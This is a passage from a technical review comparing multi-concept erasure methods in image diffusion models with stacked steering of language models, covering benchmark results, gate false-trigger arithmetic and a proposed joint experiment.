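The factor depends on which measure is used to define acceptable quality. After 50 erasures, Sculpting Memory had a CLIP score of 28.83, not far below ScaPre's, and a better FID (14.9 against 17.2), so it would also qualify at 50 if the criterion were FID. ScaPre had a clearer advantage in erasure, with only 3.9% of its pictures still showing the erased object, compared with 22.5% for Sculpting Memory.

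Erasing fifty concepts with this method takes about two minutes and 6.5 GB of memory, and the edited matrix should add no time per picture. After erasing explicit content, Deng and colleagues counted 54 exposed body parts in pictures generated from the same collection of indirect prompts, compared with 743 for the unedited model. They counted more kinds of body part than Seo and colleagues did. The UnlearnDiff attack still succeeded in 61% of attempts.

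### Fifty objects are not fifty artists

The effect of erasing many concepts depends on what they are as well as how many there are. When Deng and colleagues used UCE to erase 50 artists, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points for 50 objects. Everyday captions are full of objects, so this fits the pattern that erasure mostly harms related concepts. The kind of concept also affects how well erasure works. After erasure with MACE, 79% of pictures of the 50 objects were still recognisable, but only 3% of pictures of the 50 celebrities in Seo and colleagues' test were.

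A difference shows up even with a single target. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, introduced KSCU, which restricts training to the later denoising steps, when details appear. They compared it with ESD (the 2023 fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues) and RECE, a closed-form method related to UCE. The table shows how many concepts of the same kind remained recognisable:

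| Method | After erasing one object class | After erasing one celebrity | After erasing 50 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.9% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
| RECE | 88.9% | 52.4% | 1.2% |
| KSCU | 99.0% | 81.1% | 26.4% |

Erasing one celebrity did more harm to other celebrities than erasing one class of object did to other classes. Part of the gap comes from weaker erasure of the object classes, since these methods removed only 63 to 70% of them but all of the single celebrity. The tests also used different models and recognition programs.

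KSCU's 26% was the best result among the methods that erased nearly all of the 50 celebrities, but CPE and ETC did better in tests by Seo and colleagues, who also took their 50 targets from MACE's published list. CPE left 88% of the retained people recognisable, and ETC left 89%. For celebrities at least, the choice of method matters more than the number or kind of concept.

### One gate per concept

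Gating is another way to erase more concepts at once, because modules with fully closed gates have no effect, even if there are 1,000 of them. GLoCE, from 2025, attaches one gated low-rank module per target concept to the denoising network. It calibrates each gate to stay closed for similar concepts, and each module changes only the image features that open its gate.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared GLoCE with an ungated method, also called TEA, that retrains the text encoder. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the vectors of prompts that name the target from those of matching safe prompts, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original values.

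TEA and GLoCE were each tested by erasing 1, 5 and 10 celebrities and checking whether 100 others were still recognisable. TEA left fewer than 1% of the erased people recognisable each time, but recognition of the others fell from 89.7% after one erasure to 82.6% after ten, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model. If every further ten erasures reduced recognition by the same proportion, it would fall to 39% after 100. GLoCE kept recognition of the others close to the original level throughout, but 5.2% of the erased people were still recognisable at both 5 and 10 names. UnlearnDiff recovered erased people in 38% of attempts against GLoCE and 4% against TEA, though these rates come from only 50 pictures each.

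In Zhang and colleagues' test, GLoCE missed far more. It erased only 12% of the pictures of a single celebrity and 8% of those of 50 celebrities, while 90% of the retained people stayed recognisable. It already failed with one name, so interference can't be the main reason. The gates may have stayed closed. With artistic styles, GLoCE removed every target but left only 49% of the other styles recognisable. A gate that suits one kind of concept may be too strict or too loose for another.

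Separate modules also take memory. At SPM's 3.4 MB per concept, 1,000 adapters would need 3.4 GB, close to the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at full precision. The delay they add varies much more between designs. Farashah and colleagues found that GLoCE's modules made generation about 20% slower, and SPM adds 0.15 seconds per adapter. CPE's time per picture rose by only 0.6 seconds from 50 to 2,072 concepts, so a gate can add very little delay.

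### False triggers over a thousand gates

CPE's gates did not protect similar concepts on the long list, where people found only 54% of retained celebrities and 43% of retained characters still present. False triggers are one possible explanation, but none of these studies measures how often a gate opens by mistake. The arithmetic shows why the rate matters. If each of n gates opens wrongly on a fraction p of unrelated prompts, independently of the others, the share of prompts that open at least one is

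1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False triggers per gate | 10 gates | 100 gates | 1,000 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even low error rates add up across many gates. If each of 1,000 gates wrongly triggers an erasure on one prompt in 1,000, and the gates err independently, nearly two in three prompts will trigger at least one erasure they shouldn't.

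False triggers in real gates are correlated. A request for an unlisted actor may open many celebrity gates at once, while a request for a mountain opens none. False triggers therefore affect fewer prompts than they would if the gates were independent, but each affected prompt gets several erasures, and these prompts are the ones most like the blocklist. Some false triggers may also be too weak to visibly change the picture.

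Making each gate stricter reduces false triggers but misses more targets. Suppose a gate's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 on unrelated prompts and 4 on requests for its target. To keep false triggers to 1% of prompts overall, each of 10 gates can trigger falsely on at most 0.1% of prompts. That requires a threshold of 3.1, at which each gate misses 18% of requests for its target. With 1,000 gates, the limit for each gate falls to 0.001%, the threshold rises to 4.3, and each gate misses 60%.

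Testing each gate separately would be slow, because confirming that a gate opens on no more than 0.001% of unrelated prompts takes about 300,000 such prompts without an error. Switching on all 1,000 gates and counting the unrelated prompts that open any of them is much easier. If about 300 prompts produce no errors, the combined error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the prompts resemble real user requests.

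## How image erasure and language-model steering compare

Image researchers have erased as many as 2,072 concepts from one model, while the steering experiments above combined at most five behaviours. The two fields are hard to compare because they differ in what they change, when the change acts and how researchers test it. Image methods that use sparse autoencoders are the closest link between them. Like steering, most of these methods change activations while the model runs, but they target the same kinds of names, styles and objects as other erasure research.

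### An autoencoder that detects names

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) intervenes in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, before the prompt reaches the image network. Its autoencoder rewrites each token's 768 numbers as a sum of at most 64 features, chosen from 524,288. The team trained it on 57,000 texts containing celebrity names, artists' names and everyday captions.

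For each target, the method lists the most active features and removes any that are also on the list of a concept to be kept. It then pools what is left over all the targets. When the model runs, the autoencoder multiplies the pooled features by a negative number and rebuilds the token's vector. The method compares the rebuilt vector ê with the original e:

|e − ê|².

A large gap suggests that the prompt names a target, so the image network receives ê. If the gap is small, the network receives e unchanged. Suppose a name activates one pooled feature at 5, the feature's direction has length 1 and the multiplier is −2. The activation changes from 5 to −10, which adds 15² = 225 to the squared gap. If a prompt activates no pooled feature, the gap comes only from the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error.

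Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once. They tested 100 others and also drew pictures for 10,000 prompts that real users had written:

| Method | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | FID on user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 89.1% | – |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 11.1 |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 4.2 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.9 |

Images of the retained people were unchanged because the detector skipped their prompts. But this is an easy test, since the same 100 people had helped determine which features the method could suppress. The user prompts are a better test because neither the training nor the choice of features used them. With a strong enough multiplier, the detector correctly skipped 95% of them and missed no targets.

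An error rate of up to 5% could rise with a longer list. If all the errors came from the 50 names and each additional name added errors independently, 1,000 names would trigger the detector on up to 64% of ordinary prompts. But some errors probably come from unfamiliar text that the autoencoder rebuilds poorly, and those wouldn't increase with the number of names.

The same autoencoder also erased 100 artists. The CLIP score fell from 29.7 to 19.9 for those artists and stayed at 29.0 for 100 others. The autoencoder takes up less than 1% of the time needed to make a picture, however long the list is, but its two matrices hold about 800 million numbers, roughly four-fifths as many as the whole image model. Adding a name needs no training if the autoencoder already has features for it. In these tests it had features for all the targets because its training data included them.

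### Suppressing features in the image network

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) instead places the autoencoder after a cross-attention block of the denoising network. It suppresses a concept's features only in image regions where those features are unusually active. When removing six styles one after another, it preserved other concepts better than rival methods did.

Objects are harder to remove this way, partly because one object may be spread over several features. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, therefore train the autoencoder to give each concept a feature of its own. They compared it with SAeUron on nine objects, such as bears, cats and waterfalls, suppressing one more object at each stage. "Removed" is the share of target pictures that a classifier no longer assigns to the target, and "retained" is its accuracy on everything else:

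| Method | One object: removed | One object: retained | Nine objects: removed | Nine objects: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87% | 80% | 64% | 48% |
| SAEmnesia | 95% | 90% | 92% | 61% |

The erasures kept working because they used separate features, but accuracy on other concepts still fell by 29 points. Part of that drop may be due to which objects were chosen, because the single-object figures are averages over all 20 objects in the benchmark. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with each other, and they expect problems with vocabularies of 20,000 or more.

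Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, trace the interference to features that several concepts share. They tested this with targets that overlap by design, such as dogs in a cartoon style, where the model should still draw other cartoons and other dogs. SAeUron averaged 57% over four measures of erasure and retention. Their method, SAEParate, averaged 94.5% by training the autoencoder to give each combination a distinct pattern of features. SAEParate also avoided SAeUron's collapse in retention when they removed five objects in a row. Its autoencoder also has a more flexible encoder, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the features.

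### Two concepts in one block or in two

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, use autoencoders only to prepare a weight edit. Their method finds the cross-attention block in which a concept's features stand out most, suppresses those features and records the block's corrected outputs. It then retrains that block alone, by minimising

mean |f(x) − y|² on target prompts + λ × mean |f(x) − y|² on other prompts,

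where f is the block, x its recorded input and y the desired output. For target prompts y is the corrected output, and for other prompts it is the old one. The finished model runs without an autoencoder.

They tried two pairs of concepts. Nudity and Van Gogh's style belong to different blocks, while churches and parachutes share one:

| Concept | Block | Removed alone | Removed with its partner | FID alone | FID with its partner |
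|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Separate | 98.0% | 98.4% | 89.8 | 106.1 |
| Van Gogh | Separate | 92.4% | 92.8% | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Church | Shared | 80.0% | 64.0% | 47.1 | 66.6 |
| Parachute | Shared | 40.0% | 42.0% | 50.6 | 66.6 |

Using separate blocks preserved both erasures but didn't protect other pictures. FID rose in every row, by 11 to 18% for the pair in separate blocks and by 32 to 41% for the pair that shared one.

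Something other than the block may have caused the difference. Xiahou and colleagues edited nudity and Van Gogh separately, each from the original model, and then combined the two edited blocks. But they erased churches and parachutes in sequence, which can itself weaken earlier erasures. Retraining the shared block on both objects together would have been a fairer comparison. The sample also looks small. In tests with one picture per prompt, all their removal rates for churches and parachutes are even percentages, which suggests 50 pictures each. If so, removal of churches fell from 40 of 50 pictures to 32. With independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 13.

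Language-model results are also mixed. Van der Weij and colleagues had more success with vectors at separate layers, while Subbiah and colleagues got far more coherent text from steering at a single layer. Even if separate blocks clearly worked better in image models, the advantage might not carry over to language models. Xiahou and colleagues train each edited block to leave other prompts unaffected, so a later block should receive nearly normal input unless the prompt involves the earlier target. In contrast, a steering vector at layer 11 changes what layer 12 receives at every token.

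### The two fields side by side

| | Steering language models | Erasing image concepts |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers stack | Directions added to activations | Weight edits, adapters or small modules |
| When it acts | Usually at every token | Mainly when the prompt resembles a target, with some leakage |
| Most tested together | 5 behaviours | 2,072 concepts |
| Typical failure | Weak or reversed behaviours, then incoherent text | Loss of similar concepts, then of everyday pictures |
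| Best-supported remedy | Adjust each push to the current activation instead of adding a fixed amount | Solve for all targets together while protecting other concepts |

Five is the most that researchers tried, and nobody has shown that six or ten would fail. Part of the gap may reflect demand, because a developer may want to block thousands of names but seldom wants thousands of traits in one chatbot.

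### How many interventions act at once

Applying five steering vectors to a chatbot is more like asking an image model for a picture of five erased people than like giving it a blocklist of five names, because the chatbot needs to show all five behaviours in the same reply. A portrait of Tom Cruise needs only one erasure, even if the model has 100 names on its blocklist.

Merged adapters often failed on pictures of that kind in the DyME and Mosaic tests. Stronger methods exist for long blocklists, but the results suggest that much of the gap in scale comes from counting different things.

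Differences in scoring widen the gap further. If each of five behaviours appears in 80% of replies, independently of the others, all five appear together in only 33%. An image test with 100 erased names usually checks one name per picture, so an 80% success rate stays at 80%.

Results from language models also suggest that edits interfere less when each acts selectively. Edits to 10,000 facts can coexist when each responds mainly to its own subject, and in MAT-Steer the penalty that kept most token gates closed helped more than the one that made vectors orthogonal. But selective action isn't enough if the trigger is imprecise. SAEmnesia suppresses a feature only where it is unusually active, yet erasing nine objects still did considerable damage. UCE has no gates, and when its retain set was small, its erasures leaked into everyday pictures and ruined them.

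### Names and dispositions

Names may also be easier to separate than dispositions. Deception and dishonesty overlap in meaning, and their steering vectors point in similar directions, whereas a prompt usually makes clear whether the user means Tom Cruise or Bill Clinton.

The image results show that overlap matters even within one field. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SAeUron averaged 94% on single styles and objects but 57% on combinations of the two. The two averages use different measures, so the size of the drop is only approximate. SAEParate scored 94.5% on those combinations, which suggests that how easily concepts can be separated depends partly on how a method represents them, not only on what they mean.

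A named concept isn't necessarily compact. Xiahou and colleagues could remove nudity, a broad attribute, by suppressing one feature, but none of the five most active features for churches was enough on its own to remove them. In one-step generation, their full method removed nudity from 94% of pictures and parachutes from only 46%. Celebrities also overlap, as erasing three celebrities named Jennifer showed.

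Comparing published cosine similarities would be a misleading test of this explanation. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes what the contrasting texts share, but a celebrity's text vector still contains everything that names share. Two unrelated celebrities could therefore have a higher cosine similarity than two related traits and still be easier to separate.

### Protecting everything else

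Image erasers often receive a list of concepts to preserve, and UCE did far less damage to unlisted artists when that list was long. None of the steering methods above received a comparable list of behaviours to leave unchanged. MAT-Steer comes closest, with a penalty that keeps its gates closed on texts that already show the desired trait.

Whether a method edits weights or activations seems to matter less. Tian and colleagues change only activations, and they erased 50 celebrities with almost no damage, though they use a retain set when choosing features. A retain set isn't essential either, because ETC erased 2,072 concepts without one, although its training included other examples of what to leave alone.

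Xiahou and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 appear to favour weight edits with protection over SAeUron, which suppresses features as the model runs, but SAeUron's settings were probably too strong for that model. The protected weight edit removed the target from 95% of pictures with an FID of 82, while SAeUron removed it from 97% with an FID of 267. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, SAeUron removed the target from only 42% of pictures and had an FID of 47. A fair test would train the same suppression into the weights twice, with and without the preservation term.

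Adding a retain set to steering might also be harder than it sounds, because Hahm and colleagues' experiment with paired habits suggests that protecting a direction at one layer doesn't necessarily protect the behaviour.

### What the scores can miss

Image erasure may look more successful than it is because a ruined picture can count as an erased concept. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports visual artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, against 2% for the unedited model. SAeUron still averaged 82% on the benchmark's usual measures of erasure and retention. At a typical strength, about half of the activations it changed had lengths that the model doesn't normally produce.

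They then used the same autoencoder only to locate the concept, and replaced the affected patches with activations from elsewhere in the same picture instead of pushing features to negative values. Artefacts fell to 16%, while the removal rate barely changed, from 87% to 85%. Much of the visible damage therefore came from how hard the earlier method pushed the features, not from failing to locate the concept.

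The artefact counts come from a model that can read images, and it missed many of them. In a sample of SAEmnesia's pictures, it detected artefacts in 40%, while a majority of human judges saw them in 91%. Xiahou and colleagues found a similar problem with an older method, which appeared to remove 83% of parachutes but had made the pictures dense, abstract and cartoonish.

Steering studies have a different limitation, which is that they seldom test traits that nobody steered. Damage to language models may therefore be greater than the published scores suggest. Cassano and colleagues cite a refusal experiment in which editing autoencoder features made a language model safer but lowered its scores on unrelated tests, whichever features the researchers edited.

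These flaws affect both fields, so they don't show which one suffers more interference. A FID of 45 and a coherence grade of 82 have no common scale, and neither do a 5-point loss of recognisable faces and a 5-point loss on a knowledge test.

### An experiment that would compare them directly

A direct comparison needs one image model, one language model and the same kind of task in both. Suppression is the easiest task to match. Researchers could choose 100 people whom the image model should not draw and the language model should not discuss. They could also choose 100 general attributes to suppress, such as gloomy lighting in pictures or flattery in text.

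Researchers would first tune each intervention alone until it removed the same share of its target, say 80%, and drop any that couldn't reach that share without lowering unrelated scores by more than one point. To match overlap, they would measure how much each intervention, applied alone, suppresses every other target. They could then assemble sets with the same average side effect in both models. This is better than matching cosine similarities, which come from different spaces and predict side effects poorly.

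Next they would apply 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 interventions, with several random sets of each size. Three other conditions should vary independently:

- whether an intervention acts on every prompt or only on those that involve its target
- whether a prompt involves one target or several
- whether the method receives a retain set

For every combination, the researchers would test the targets, similar concepts that are on neither list, and unrelated abilities. They would also have people judge a sample of each combination's outputs.

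The results could help show which explanation is right. If the gap depends on how many interventions act at once, gated suppression of 100 names should work about as well in the language model as in the image model, and ungated suppression of 100 attributes should damage both. If names are inherently easier to suppress than attributes, suppressing them should work better in both models, even with equally precise gates and matched side effects. If protection explains the gap, adding a retain set should bring the language model's results much closer to the image model's.

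To detect an interaction of 5 points between two interventions with success rates near 80%, the experiment would need about 2,000 outputs in each of the four conditions, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. Long stacks are harder to test because the additive prediction for 100 interventions sums 100 differences from the same baseline, so an error of 0.1 points in that baseline becomes an error of about 10 points in the prediction. For these stacks, researchers would need either a very precise baseline or estimates of the separate effects fitted across many random sets of interventions.
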